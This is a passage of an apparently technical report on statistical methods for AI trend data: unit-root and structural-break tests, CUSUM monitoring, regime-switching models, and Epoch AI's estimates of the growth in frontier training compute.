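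If neither test rejects, the series is probably too short to settle the question, and reporting only the ADF result would make the data seem to support a random walk when they don't. If both tests reject, the analyst may have chosen the wrong number of lags, or the shocks may fade in a way that neither model allows, such as much more slowly than by a constant fraction each year.

### How much power the tests have

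Arltová and Fedorová measured the power of several tests on short series. They simulated 3,000 stationary series for each value of ρ from 0.01 to 0.99 and counted how often each test correctly rejected a unit root at the 5% level. The series had no trend, which makes a unit root easier to reject than it would be in most AI data.

| Length of series | ADF | Phillips-Perron | DF-GLS |
|---|---|---|---|
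| 25 | About 70% at best, when ρ is below 0.15 | Above 80% when ρ is below 0.2 | Below 40% for every ρ |
| 50 | Close to 100% when ρ is below 0.2 | Close to 100% when ρ is below 0.4 | Below 70% for every ρ |
| 100 | Close to 100% up to a ρ of 0.6 | Close to 100% up to a ρ of 0.7 | About 80% up to a ρ of 0.7 |

With 25 points, the ADF test missed a stationary series more than half the time once ρ, the share of a shock that remains after one period, exceeded 0.3. The test's power fell further as ρ rose.

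The same study shows that DF-GLS can lose its advantage in short series. On true random walks of 25 points, it falsely rejected the unit root 10.0% of the time, twice the intended 5%, compared with 4.6% for ADF and 3.8% for Phillips-Perron.

For values of ρ closer to 1, Enders gives exact figures for series of 100 points. These also have no trend, and the tests use the 5% level:

| ρ | Dickey-Fuller | DF-GLS |
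|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| 0.90 | 33.1% | 79.0% |
| 0.95 | 12.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.99 | 5.8% | 11.1% |

These figures can also be used to estimate power for shorter series, because when ρ is near 1, power depends mainly on T(1 − ρ), the length of the series times the rate at which shocks fade. This product is 5 for 100 points with a ρ of 0.95, 50 points with a ρ of 0.9, and 25 points with a ρ of 0.8, so in all three cases the Dickey-Fuller test should detect stationarity about 13% of the time. With 50 points and a ρ of 0.8, the product is 10 and the power is about a third. With 25 points and a ρ of 0.9, the power is between 6% and 13%, little better than the 5% rate of false rejections. Adding a trend or lags to the test would lower all of these figures.

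A better test could not have much more power. Elliott and his co-authors calculated a power envelope, the highest power that any test of this kind can reach in a large sample with normally distributed shocks. When the test allows for a trend, the envelope reaches 50% at T(1 − ρ) = 13.5, which is why their procedure uses that number. This means a ρ of 0.73 for 50 observations. For 25 observations it means roughly 0.46, although the approximation is crude when ρ is that far from 1.

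Even Nelson and Plosser's data did not meet this standard. Their series for real national product has 62 yearly values. If the true ρ was 0.825, as they estimated, T(1 − ρ) was about 11, so the best possible test would have missed the return to trend more than half the time.

Gonzalo and Lee (1996) argue that economists have unfairly singled out unit-root tests for criticism. In their simulations, Dickey-Fuller tests had problems with low power and false rejections that were similar to, and often smaller than, those of ordinary t-tests about stationary values of ρ. An analyst trying to distinguish a ρ of 0.6 from one of 0.8 in a short series would face much the same problem. However, this result does not make the Dickey-Fuller test any more powerful on a series of only 25 points.

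### Why a longer span helps more than denser sampling

AI researchers would gain very little power by using monthly data instead of yearly data. Shiller and Perron showed in 1985 that a test's power, like the precision of an estimated growth rate, depends mostly on the number of years the data cover.

Suppose that 80% of a shock survives each year, so ρ is 0.8. With 25 years of yearly data, T(1 − ρ) is 5. Monthly data over the same period give 300 observations, but 98.16% of a shock survives from one month to the next, so the product is 300 × 0.0184, or about 5.5. Twelve times as many observations raise it by only about a tenth, while 50 years of yearly data would double it to 10.

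We can tell that a series returns to its trend only by observing it leave the trend and come back. If a return typically takes several years, 25 years of data contain only a few returns, and measuring more often within those years does not add more.

The half-life of a shock is the time in which half of it disappears. With a trend and frequent observations, the power envelope implies that even the best test has at least a 50% chance of detecting stationarity only if the half-life is at most about a twentieth of the span of the data. This is a large-sample approximation, so it gives only an order of magnitude for short series.

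Epoch AI's capability records cover about three and a quarter years, so the rule requires a half-life of about two months. The required half-life is about four months for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, and about ten months for the compute of notable models since 2010. The effects of a delayed data centre or a chip shortage seem unlikely to fade that fast. If they fade over two or three years, the compute series is trend-stationary, but a unit-root test would probably fail to detect this.

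Analysts can also gain power by combining several series. Im, Pesaran and Shin developed a panel test that runs an ADF regression on each series and averages the t-ratios. Averaging reduces noise, so the threshold is less extreme. Enders gives a 5% threshold of −2.62 for the average of ten series with 25 observations each, including a trend, compared with −3.60 for a single series. When he applies the method to the real exchange rates of eight countries, the individual tests reject a unit root for only two, but the average t-ratio of −2.44 is more negative than the threshold of about −2.06, so the panel test rejects.

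This method has two limitations that matter for AI data. A rejection shows only that at least one series is stationary, without identifying which. The test also assumes that the series have independent shocks. In Enders's example, the shocks to the French and German rates had a correlation of 0.67. The compute, prices and scores of AI models probably share many shocks too, since they depend on the same chips and the same few companies. Ten such series may contain little more information than two or three independent ones. Subtracting the average of all the series at each date removes part of the common movement, but if that average is a random walk, subtracting it also removes the random walk that the test is meant to detect.

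### Stationary near-twins

More years of data raise the power of a test against any particular value of ρ below 1. But Cochrane (1991) and Blough (1992) pointed out that in a finite sample of any length, every process with a unit root can be matched by a stationary process that produces almost the same data, and vice versa.

A stationary series can behave almost exactly like a random walk. If ρ is 0.9999, for example, 99.75% of each shock remains after 25 years, and no test could distinguish 25 years of the series from a random walk.

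Less obviously, a series with a unit root can look trend-stationary for any practical purpose. Suppose a series consists of a line with independent shocks around it, plus a random walk whose volatility is one hundredth of the size of those shocks. The series has a unit root because the walk has no tendency to return to the line. But after 25 years the walk has typically moved by only a twentieth of the size of one ordinary shock, and it would take 10,000 years to move by as much as one.

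Blough concluded from this that a test that limits false rejections to 5% for every possible unit-root process has no more than about 5% power against any stationary process. If a test usually rejects a unit root for independent shocks around a line, it must also usually reject for the same series with the tiny random walk added, since the data are almost identical. But that series has a unit root, so the rejection is an error. The power figures above are higher only because the simulations restrict the null hypothesis to simple cases, such as a pure random walk. An analyst who uses those figures is assuming that real data resemble the simple cases.

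The near-twins are less troubling for someone who only wants a forecast. Suppose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the trend line is known, and the forecast is for five years ahead. Multiplying and dividing the forecast by the factor in the table below gives a 95% interval. The last column gives the approximate power of a Dickey-Fuller test on 25 points without a trend, scaled from Enders's figures.

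| ρ | Five-year factor | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 0.96 | 3.4 | 6% |
| 1 | 3.7 | (5% false rejections) |

A test can hardly ever distinguish a ρ of 0.96 from 1, but this matters little over the five years the table covers, because the two values give similar intervals. Over several decades, their intervals also differ widely. Mistaking a ρ of 0.6 or 0.8 for 1 matters more, because these values justify a much narrower interval even over five years, and a test on 25 points will usually not detect them. That difficulty comes from the short span of the data, so it will shrink as the years pass, unlike the difficulty of distinguishing values very close to 1.

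### Whether a weak test can still improve forecasts

A unit-root test can be useful even if it doesn't identify the true process, because a forecaster can use it to choose between two models and judge it by the resulting forecast errors. Enders notes that when a series is stationary but ρ is close to 1, a model in changes usually gives better one-step forecasts than a stationary model. The test's tendency to accept a unit root in such cases therefore doesn't usually harm short-range forecasts.

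By a rough calculation, testing for a unit root before choosing a model can reduce forecast error even in a short series. Suppose that a series of 25 points is equally likely to be a random walk or a line with independent shocks, and that the forecast looks five periods ahead. By Clements and Hendry's formulas, wrongly using the random walk doubles the expected squared error, while wrongly using the line multiplies it by six. Always using the random walk therefore gives, on average, 1.5 times the expected squared error of the correct model. Using the line only when an ADF test rejects a unit root lowers that average to about 1.3, if the test rejects about 70% of the time when the line is correct and 5% of the time when it is not.

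If 80% of each shock instead carries over to the next period, the test correctly rejects only about 13% of the time. Both forecasters then average about 1.3 times the error of the correct model, so testing doesn't improve the forecasts. These figures assume that the parameters are known and that the test result is unrelated to how far the series has moved from its trend line. They suggest that testing a short series is worthwhile mainly when shocks fade very quickly.

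Farmer and Lafond, citing Blough, judged most of their technology cost series much too short for unit-root tests to be effective. They compared forecasts with outcomes instead, and the forecast errors were consistent with a unit root. Most AI price series are even shorter, so the same judgement applies at least as strongly to them.

### Bayesian odds

A standard test treats its two hypotheses unequally, because it rejects the null hypothesis only if the evidence against it is strong. Bayesian methods instead assign a probability to each. The analyst starts with prior odds, which express how plausible a unit root seems before looking at the data, and multiplies them by the Bayes factor to get the posterior odds. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is a unit root divided by their probability if the series is stationary.

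For example, if the Bayes factor is 3 in favour of a unit root, an analyst who began with even odds would end with a probability of 75%, and one who began with odds of four to one against would end with 43%. Both have used the data correctly, and a reader can see that they differ only in their starting odds.

The analyst also needs a second, less obvious prior about which values of ρ are plausible if the series is stationary, since any value below 1 is possible. Suppose a Dickey-Fuller test on 100 points does not reject a unit root, and the analyst knows only that result. It occurs 95% of the time if ρ is 1. By Enders's power figures, it occurs 12.6% of the time if ρ is 0.8 and 87.3% of the time if ρ is 0.95. The Bayes factor in favour of a unit root is therefore about 7.5 if the stationary alternative is 0.8, but only about 1.1 if it is 0.95. With even prior odds, the probability of a unit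 root is 88% in the first case and 52% in the second.

Stock (1994), in *Deciding between I(1) and I(0)*, observes that researchers have reached different conclusions using different priors that they called flat or uninformative. He proposes a method that needs prior probabilities only for the two hypotheses, that the series is stationary and that it has a unit root. The method removes the trend from the series and forms the running total of what remains, as the KPSS test does. In large samples, a summary statistic of that running total has one known distribution if the series is stationary and another if it has a unit root. The ratio of the two probabilities at the observed value is the Bayes factor. As the series grows longer, the factor goes to zero for a stationary series and to infinity for one with a unit root.

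This avoids having to choose a prior for ρ, but only by relying on large-sample distributions. A series with ρ = 0.95 is stationary in theory, but 25 observations of it look much more like a random walk. For short AI series, it may be more honest to state a few plausible values of ρ and report the odds for each.

Stock also applied his method to Nelson and Plosser's data. When he removed a straight line from each series, the odds largely supported their original conclusions. When he allowed the slope of the line to change once, at an unknown date, most of the Bayes factors were close to 1, so data that had seemed to favour a unit root no longer favoured either hypothesis.

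## Finding a change of slope: break tests and the record of training compute

Tests for a structural break compare a single trend for a whole series with separate trends before and after some date. They are reliable when the analyst knows the date in advance and the shocks are independent. Records of AI training compute rarely meet either condition. The breaks researchers have found also depend heavily on which models they count as the frontier.

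### A known date: the Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest version in 1960. The analyst picks a date without looking at the data, for example the year in which a new type of chip went on sale, and then fits the model three times: to the whole series, to the part before the date and to the part after it. Let SSR be the sum of squared residuals from each fit, k the number of coefficients and T the number of observations. The test statistic is:

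F = [(SSR(whole) − SSR(before) − SSR(after)) / k] / [(SSR(before) + SSR(after)) / (T − 2k)]

Two separate fits never leave a larger sum of squared residuals than a single fit. The numerator of F is the reduction in that sum per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the typical squared residual that remains after the two fits. If there is no break, F averages about 1.

Suppose an analyst has 20 yearly changes in the logarithm of training compute. They average 1.9 over the first ten years (growth of 6.7× a year) and 1.4 over the last ten (4.1×), with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each average. The model is a constant drift, so k is 1. The separate fits leave a total SSR of 4.5 and the single fit leaves 5.75, so F is 1.25 / 0.25, or 5.0. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 4.41, so the analyst can conclude that growth slowed.

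### An unknown date: the sup-F test

More often, someone sees a bend in a chart and tests for a break there. The Chow threshold is then too low, because the analyst has in effect run the test at every date and reported the largest result. Even a stable series has some date at which its two parts differ more than usual. If the search covers the middle 70% of a long series and the model has one coefficient, the largest F exceeds the ordinary 5% threshold of 3.84 in about 40% of series with no break.

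Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that analysts should use the largest value openly, as Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recount. Nobody had general thresholds for it until Donald Andrews derived them in 1993. His sup-F test computes the Chow statistic at every allowed date, keeps the maximum (the supremum, hence the name) and compares it with a higher threshold. These are the large-sample thresholds for a search that leaves out 15% of the data at each end, with the corrections that Andrews published in 2003:

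| Significance level | One coefficient, known date | One coefficient, searched date | Two coefficients, known date | Two coefficients, searched date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.71 | 7.12 | 2.30 | 5.00 |
| 5% | 3.84 | 8.68 | 3.00 | 5.86 |
| 1% | 6.63 | 12.16 | 4.61 | 7.78 |

The F of 5.0 in the example is significant if the analyst knew the date, but nowhere near significant if the data suggested it.

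Leaving out the ends, or trimming, is necessary because a line fitted to two or three points can have almost any slope. Without trimming, the largest F would keep growing as the series got longer. Wider searches need higher thresholds. In tables by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, the 5% threshold for one coefficient is 7.86 with 25% trimmed from each end and 9.63 with only 5% trimmed. But trimming also prevents the test from finding a recent break. With 20 yearly observations and 15% trimming, it does not check for a break in the last three years, often the period forecasters care about most.

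Andrews's thresholds also assume that the explanatory variables have no trend, so they do not apply to a regression on the date, which rises steadily. A test for a bend in a fitted trend line therefore needs its own thresholds, usually from simulation. Testing the yearly changes avoids this problem, because a change in drift is a shift in their average.

In a short series, the test is unlikely to detect a break unless it is large. The compute record since 2010 has about 16 yearly changes. If their volatility is 0.5 and the drift changes halfway through, the difference between the average yearly change before and after the break has a standard error of 0.25. For an even chance of passing the 5% threshold, the true difference has to be about 0.74, which means that the yearly growth factor roughly doubles or halves. The test would almost always miss a slowdown from 5× to 4× a year.

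Even when the test finds a break, its date remains uncertain. Casini and Perron explain that a longer series locates the break more precisely as a fraction of the sample, but not to the exact year. Observations far from the break carry almost no information about when it happened. The precision of the date depends mainly on how large the break is compared with the shocks around it.

### Several breaks

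A test for a single break can fail badly when a series has more than one. If growth speeds up and later returns to its old rate, no single date separates a slow period from a fast one. Bai and Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. For a given number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that minimise the total SSR, subject to a minimum length for each segment. A program needs to fit each possible segment only once, and a series of T points has at most T(T + 1)/2 of them, or 210 for 20 points. It then adds up the segments' SSRs to compare different combinations of dates.

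The number of breaks is harder to settle than their dates. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) lists Bai and Perron's three kinds of test. The first compares no breaks with a fixed number, the second compares no breaks with any number up to a maximum, and the third compares some number of breaks with one more. Casini and Perron warn that starting at zero and adding breaks until a test fails to reject the current number often stops too early, particularly when two breaks offset each other. They recommend first using the second kind of test to check whether there are any breaks, then counting them one at a time. *sysbreak* (2026), a software package for these tests, uses the same order and gives a maximum of three breaks as an example.

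Many analysts choose the number of breaks with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead. For a least-squares fit with p estimated parameters, and leaving out constants, it is:

BIC = T ln(SSR/T) + p ln T

A lower BIC is better. With 20 observations, each extra parameter adds 3.0 points. A bend in the trend adds two parameters, a new slope and a date, so it has to reduce the SSR by about a quarter to lower the BIC. The BIC is easy to compute and can compare models that no standard test covers, such as a bent line and a hyperbola. However, Casini and Perron report simulations in which the sequential tests chose the number of breaks more accurately than information criteria did.

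AI data series are short, which limits all of these methods. If 20 yearly points contain three breaks, the average segment has five points, so each slope is estimated from very little data.

### Watching for a break as data arrive

All of these tests are designed for a finished series, but a forecaster who relies on a trend wants to know soon after it stops holding. Repeating an ordinary 5% test each year does not solve this, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each repetition and approaches certainty.

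CUSUM (cumulative sum) tests handle this by adding up forecast errors. In the version Brown, Durbin and Evans published in 1975, the analyst fits the model to the data up to each date, predicts the next value, divides the forecast error by its standard deviation and adds the result to a running total. If the model is stable, positive and negative errors largely cancel. After a break, the errors tend to have the same sign and the total drifts away from zero. The analyst rejects stability if the total crosses a boundary that widens over time. With 16 forecast errors, the 5% boundary starts at about ±3.8 and ends at about ±11.4. In 1996, Chu, Stinchcombe and White adapted the idea to data that are still arriving, with boundaries that keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% however long the monitoring continues.

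The time such a test takes to detect a break depends on the size of the break relative to the volatility. Suppose compute has grown fivefold a year with a volatility of 0.5 on the log scale, and growth then falls to 2.5× a year. Each year's growth then falls short by an average of 0.69 on the log scale, or 1.4 annual standard deviations. After n years, the expected total shortfall is 1.4n annual standard deviations and the noise in that total is √n, so the shortfall reaches twice the noise in about two years. If growth falls only to 4× a year, the same calculation gives 20 years. Real monitoring boundaries are higher than two standard deviations, so both delays are longer in practice.

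CUSUM tests also tend to have less power than the sup-F test when the series is complete. *Partial Sum Processes of Residual-Based and Wald-type Break-Point Statistics* (2022) shows why by writing both as functions of the same running total. In a complete series, that total starts and ends at zero, so it varies little near either end. Sup-F-type tests divide by a factor that corrects for this, but CUSUM tests do not.

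### What autocorrelation does to the tests

If the series is a random walk, a Chow test on its level finds breaks that do not exist. The random walk wanders around any single line, and two lines can follow it more closely than one. For n points of a random walk with volatility σ, the expected SSR around a fitted line is:

σ²(n² − 4)/15

For a 20-point random walk with constant drift, fitting one line leaves an average residual sum of squares of 26.4σ², where σ² is the variance of the random steps. Fitting a separate line to each half leaves 6.4σ² per half, or 12.8σ² in total. Putting these averages into the Chow formula gives an F of 8.5, above the 5% threshold of about 3.6, even though the drift never changed and the analyst did not search for the best-fitting break date. With 40 points, F rises to about 18, so more data strengthens the false evidence of a break.

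The BIC has the same weakness. Fitting two lines instead of one roughly halves the expected SSR of a 20-point random walk, which lowers the first term by about 14.5 points, while the three extra parameters add only 9. Using these averages, the BIC is more than 5 points lower with a break, and about 17 points lower if the series has 40 observations. CUSUM tests on the level also raise false alarms, because a random walk that has moved away from its old line stays away and the errors accumulate on one side.

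Testing the yearly changes removes most of this problem, unless the changes are correlated. They can be correlated if, for example, a chip shortage holds back growth for two years in a row. If the correlation between successive changes is 0.3 and fades geometrically, the F statistic is too large by a factor of about 1.9. If the series is instead trend-stationary, growth rebounds after bad years, which makes the F statistic too small, and the test misses real breaks.

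Robust versions of the sup-F test, including one in *sysbreak*, estimate the autocorrelation and adjust for it. Casini and Perron warn that an unmodelled break makes neighbouring residuals similar, as autocorrelation does, so a larger break can lead to a larger correction. In some tests, including CUSUM tests, power then falls towards zero as the break grows. Casini and Perron recommend sup-F tests partly because these model the break explicitly, which avoids the problem when there is only one break.

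Some newer tests aim to be valid whether or not the series has a unit root. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009) compute one statistic for a change of slope from the level of the series and another from its changes, then weight the two according to whether the data look like a series with a unit root. Perron and Yabu (2009) estimate ρ, the fraction of a deviation that survives into the next period, and set it to 1 if the estimate is within 1/√T of 1, where T is the number of observations. With 17 yearly values, their test treats any estimate above about 0.76 as a unit root. These newer tests have much better false-alarm rates in long series, but in short series they still depend on a rough estimate of ρ.

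### A broken trend can look like a random walk

Conversely, an analyst who ignores a single break in a trend-stationary series can mistake the series for a random walk. Perron showed in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) that this mistake could undermine Nelson and Plosser's conclusion about the American economy.

Suppose a series follows a trend with independent shocks of 0.5, and its growth rate rises by 0.5 halfway through a 20-year record. A single straight line fitted to the series is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, by up to 1.25 on the log scale, and the series stays below the line for about ten years in a row. In a Dickey-Fuller test, these long stretches away from the line look like shocks that fade slowly. The correlation between neighbouring deviations is roughly 0.6, although the true ρ is zero. With 40 years of data and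 the same break, the gaps are twice as large and the correlation is close to 0.9. Perron proved that the standard tests cannot reliably reject a unit root in such a series, however long it is.

Perron solved this by adding terms for the break to the Dickey-Fuller regression and calculating new thresholds. For the Nelson-Plosser data, he placed the break at the stock market crash of 1929 and rejected a unit root for 11 of the 14 series. Nelson and Plosser had already rejected one for the unemployment rate, so Perron reclassified the other ten as trend-stationary. He could not reject a unit root for consumer prices, the interest rate or the velocity of money (how often money changes hands).

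Critics objected that Perron had not chosen 1929 independently of the data, since it was well known that output had collapsed after the crash. Lawrence Christiano argued, as summarised in Cheung (1994), *Aggregate output dynamics in the twentieth century*, that picking a date because it stands out in the data biases the test towards finding a break, which is also the problem with the Chow test. Zivot and Andrews (1992) therefore made the search for a date part of the test. They ran the test at every possible date, kept the result least favourable to a unit root and made the threshold stricter to allow for the search. In a long series, the 5% threshold for the t-ratio is −3.41 with no break, −3.96 with a change of slope at a known date in the middle and −4.42 with a change of slope at a date found by searching.

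With the stricter thresholds, Zivot and Andrews could no longer reject a unit root at the 5% level for four of Perron's ten series: output per person, the general price level, the money stock and real wages. For real output, nominal output and industrial production, they found stronger evidence against a unit root than Perron had. But their null hypothesis is a random walk with no break, so the test could also reject it when the series is a random walk whose drift changed once.

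Cheung applied similar tests to output per person in seven large economies from 1900 to 1990. The standard Dickey-Fuller test did not reject a unit root for any of them. When he allowed the slope to change at a date chosen by the data, and excluded 13 years at each end, the test rejected a unit root at the 5% level only for Canada (break in 1933) and the United States (break in 1932). Cheung concluded from a wider set of tests that all seven economies follow broken trends, but the slope test alone supports this for only two, even with 91 years of data. The record of training compute since 2010 covers less than a fifth of that span.

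### Early estimates for training compute

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the first widely cited trend in *AI and Compute* (2018). They examined 15 AI systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown more than 11× a year.

The trend failed almost immediately. The largest system of 2017 by training compute was AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, and the largest of 2020 was GPT-3. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. It used only 1.5 times as much, according to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who concluded that growth had stalled.

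With a much larger dataset of 123 notable systems, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, proposed a different account. They divided the history into three eras, with two separate trends running side by side in the last of them:

| Trend | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5× |
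| Deep learning, regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3× |

Sevilla and colleagues set the dates without a break test. They chose 2010 because, by then, researchers were using graphics chips to train large models and several deep neural networks had achieved competitive results. Starting the era in 2012, the year of the image-recognition network AlexNet, hardly changed the growth rate. The exact date of the first break also matters little because growth nearly tripled, from 1.5× to 4.3× a year, and the intervals for the two rates are far apart.

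The second division is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues decided by eye which models belonged to the large-scale trend, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. They then found a numerical rule that reproduced their choice: a model counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of its time. Other thresholds gave similar growth rates, but they wrote that other interpretations were possible. No test of the kind Andrews proposed would account for this selection, because the analysts chose both the date and the group of models after seeing the chart.

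Their data show how much allowing for a jump between trend lines can change the result. Across all models, training compute doubled every 3.7 months from September 2012 to December 2017 and every 4.5 months from then until February 2022. A single line through both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either part, because the first period's line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second's starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, some 20 times lower. This drop reflects the many more models of moderate size in the later data, not a sudden fall in compute at the end of 2017. An analyst who fits separate lines and looks only at the slopes would report rapid growth in both periods and overlook the drop between them.

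### The slowdown around 2018

By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 training compute estimates for models since 2010, more than three times as many as in 2022. It replaced the old definition of large-scale models with a simpler one, the ten largest models at any date. Under the new definition, the training compute of large-scale models grew by 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, while the old definition gave 3.7× on the same data.

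Epoch AI then compared a single exponential with three alternatives: an exponential whose growth rate changes once, one that can also jump, and a hyperbola. It picked the break date with the lowest BIC and required at least ten AI models on each side. For all notable models, no alternative was reliably better than the single exponential. The 90% interval for the date of a possible change in growth rate ran from November 2013 to October 2023, nearly the whole period. The interval for growth after the change ran from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year because some of the candidate dates left only a short segment at the end.

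For the ten largest models, the evidence for a break looked much stronger. Adding a change of slope in January 2018 lowered the BIC by 21 points, and fits with a break outperformed those without one in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. After the break, compute grew 4.2× a year, with a 90% interval from 3.6× to 4.9×. The interval for the break date ran from October 2016 to August 2019.

This result leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. If they are included, the BIC favours the break by 38 points, and growth after the break drops to 3.3× a year. Much of the apparent size of the slowdown therefore depends on two models. Epoch AI cautions that neither the date of the break nor the growth rates are robust.

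The statistical evidence may also be weaker than it appears. The BIC and the bootstrap both treat each model's distance from the trend as independent of the others. If the frontier follows a random walk, these methods can strongly favour a break even when the drift has not changed. Epoch AI also checked how well each curve predicted models left out of the fit. Without the AlphaGo systems, the average squared error fell only from 0.53 with a single exponential to 0.51 with a change of slope. Even this check may favour the break slightly, because the fit still includes models close in time to those left out.

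Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could expand them quickly up to about 10²² FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters. If that is right, the break was a one-time event and is little help in predicting when another might come. A series that switches back and forth between growth rates would need a different model.

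Language models have a similar break at a later date. Training compute for the ten largest language models at any time grew more slowly after about June 2020 (90% interval April 2019 to December 2021), at 5.0× a year. Epoch AI attributes the earlier, faster growth to language models starting far below the largest AI systems and catching up with them around the time of GPT-3. The break is specific to language models, so it could have happened without any change in the supply of compute that year.

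### Current growth

Epoch AI still estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports a similar rate of 4.8×, with an interval of 4.1× to 5.6× and an R-squared of 0.91.

These intervals are probably too narrow if shocks to compute are permanent. With a volatility of 0.5 and six years of data, the 90% interval for the drift of a random walk would run from about 3.6× to 7× a year. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but the volatility would have to be below about 0.35 for the interval to be as narrow as the one Epoch AI reports.

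Some breaks can be predicted from the causes of growth. Training compute has grown partly because runs have become longer, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated that compute would grow 3.2× a year (90% interval 2.3× to 4.3×) if every run lasted exactly a year. A forecaster could therefore expect growth to fall from about 4.8× to 3.2× a year once developers reach a limit on duration. By the CUSUM calculation above, a slowdown of that size would take about six years to detect at two standard deviations if volatility is 0.5, but someone who tracks training durations could see it much sooner.

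Chip sales may already show a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 but only about 2.5× a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training runs still grows 5× a year, it doubles every year relative to the computing power of the chips sold in a quarter. Running training for longer and devoting a larger share of chips to a single model can sustain this only for a while.

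### A break in compute or an error in the estimates

Developers have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use, so recent points in the series are largely outside estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes the training that follows the initial stage of learning from text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

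A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in the middle of 2026 would be far below the compute trend. At 5× a year, growth from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 would reach nearly 4 × 10²⁷ by then. A 10²⁶ FLOP model would imply growth of only about 1.6× a year since GPT-4.

This does not show that frontier compute has slowed to that rate. Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, and the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the largest ones may well have used more. Other developers may also train less efficiently. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', though the company has no access to their figures. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 could be accurate even if every estimate for Claude was too high.

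What an error does to the trend depends on whether it changes over time. Let m(t) be the error in the logarithm of compute:

estimated y(t) = true y(t) + m(t)

If outsiders have always overestimated by a factor of three, m(t) is constant, so the whole line is too high but its slope is right and no break appears. An overestimate that begins at a particular date creates a jump, and one that grows steadily changes the slope. For example, if estimates were accurate in 2020 and three times too high by 2026, the error would multiply apparent growth by 1.2 each year, so a true rate of 4.2× a year would look like 5×. If the same error developed over only the last two years, it would multiply apparent growth by 1.7 a year, enough to hide a slowdown from 5× to 2.9×.

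Errors of this kind are plausible because better training methods make models more capable without extra compute. An analyst who estimates a model's compute partly from its performance, or from the growth of earlier models, will overestimate it by a growing margin as methods improve. The estimates may then stay on the old trend after the true series has left it, in which case no break test on the estimates could detect the change.

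Random errors matter less for the slope. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of two, so they multiplied each one by a random number between ½ and 2. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. They largely average out over 72 models and have little effect on the trend. But the error in the difference between two single records would have a standard deviation of nearly 0.6, which is larger than the yearly volatility assumed here. A break that rests on a few record-setting models could therefore easily be an artefact. Because the bootstrap draws each error independently, it also cannot represent a bias that affects all recent models.

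Models missing from the data can also create a break. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Had the record kept growing 5× a year, it would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. It may have stayed flat because growth stopped, or because developers no longer disclose enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs. Sevilla and colleagues raised the possibility that the slowdown after 2016 also appeared because some companies kept large models secret.

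Spending figures are a partial check because they do not depend on guesses about individual models. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown by about 3× a year. A sudden collapse in available compute therefore cannot explain why most Claude models used less than outsiders thought. But this money also pays for research experiments and for running models for customers, so total spending can quadruple each year while the largest training run grows much more slowly. To tell a real break from an estimation error, analysts would need developers to disclose the compute used in individual runs, for enough years before and after the suspected break.

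## Regime-switching models, and what one observed switch can teach

A break test can date a past change in growth, but it doesn't estimate the probability of another. A regime-switching model can estimate that probability if the series has switched often enough to show how long each growth rate tends to last. The best-known AI capability series has one clear switch in four years, which is almost no evidence about when to expect the next.

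### Two growth rates and a hidden state

Economists first used regime-switching models in the 1970s, but James Hamilton's work made them popular. In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989), he modeled an economy's average growth rate as occasionally jumping between a few values. The analyst sees only the growth figures and has to infer from them which value applies.

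Let g(t) be the growth of a series in year t, and let s(t) be its state, or regime, in that year. With two states, the simplest version is:

g(t) = m(s(t)) + e(t)

Growth averages m₁ in state 1 and m₂ in state 2, and e(t) is an ordinary shock. The state follows a Markov chain, which means that the probability of next year's state depends only on this year's state. A transition matrix lists these probabilities. Suppose that each state has a 90% chance of lasting another year:

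| | Slow next year | Fast next year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow this year | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fast this year | 0.1 | 0.9 |

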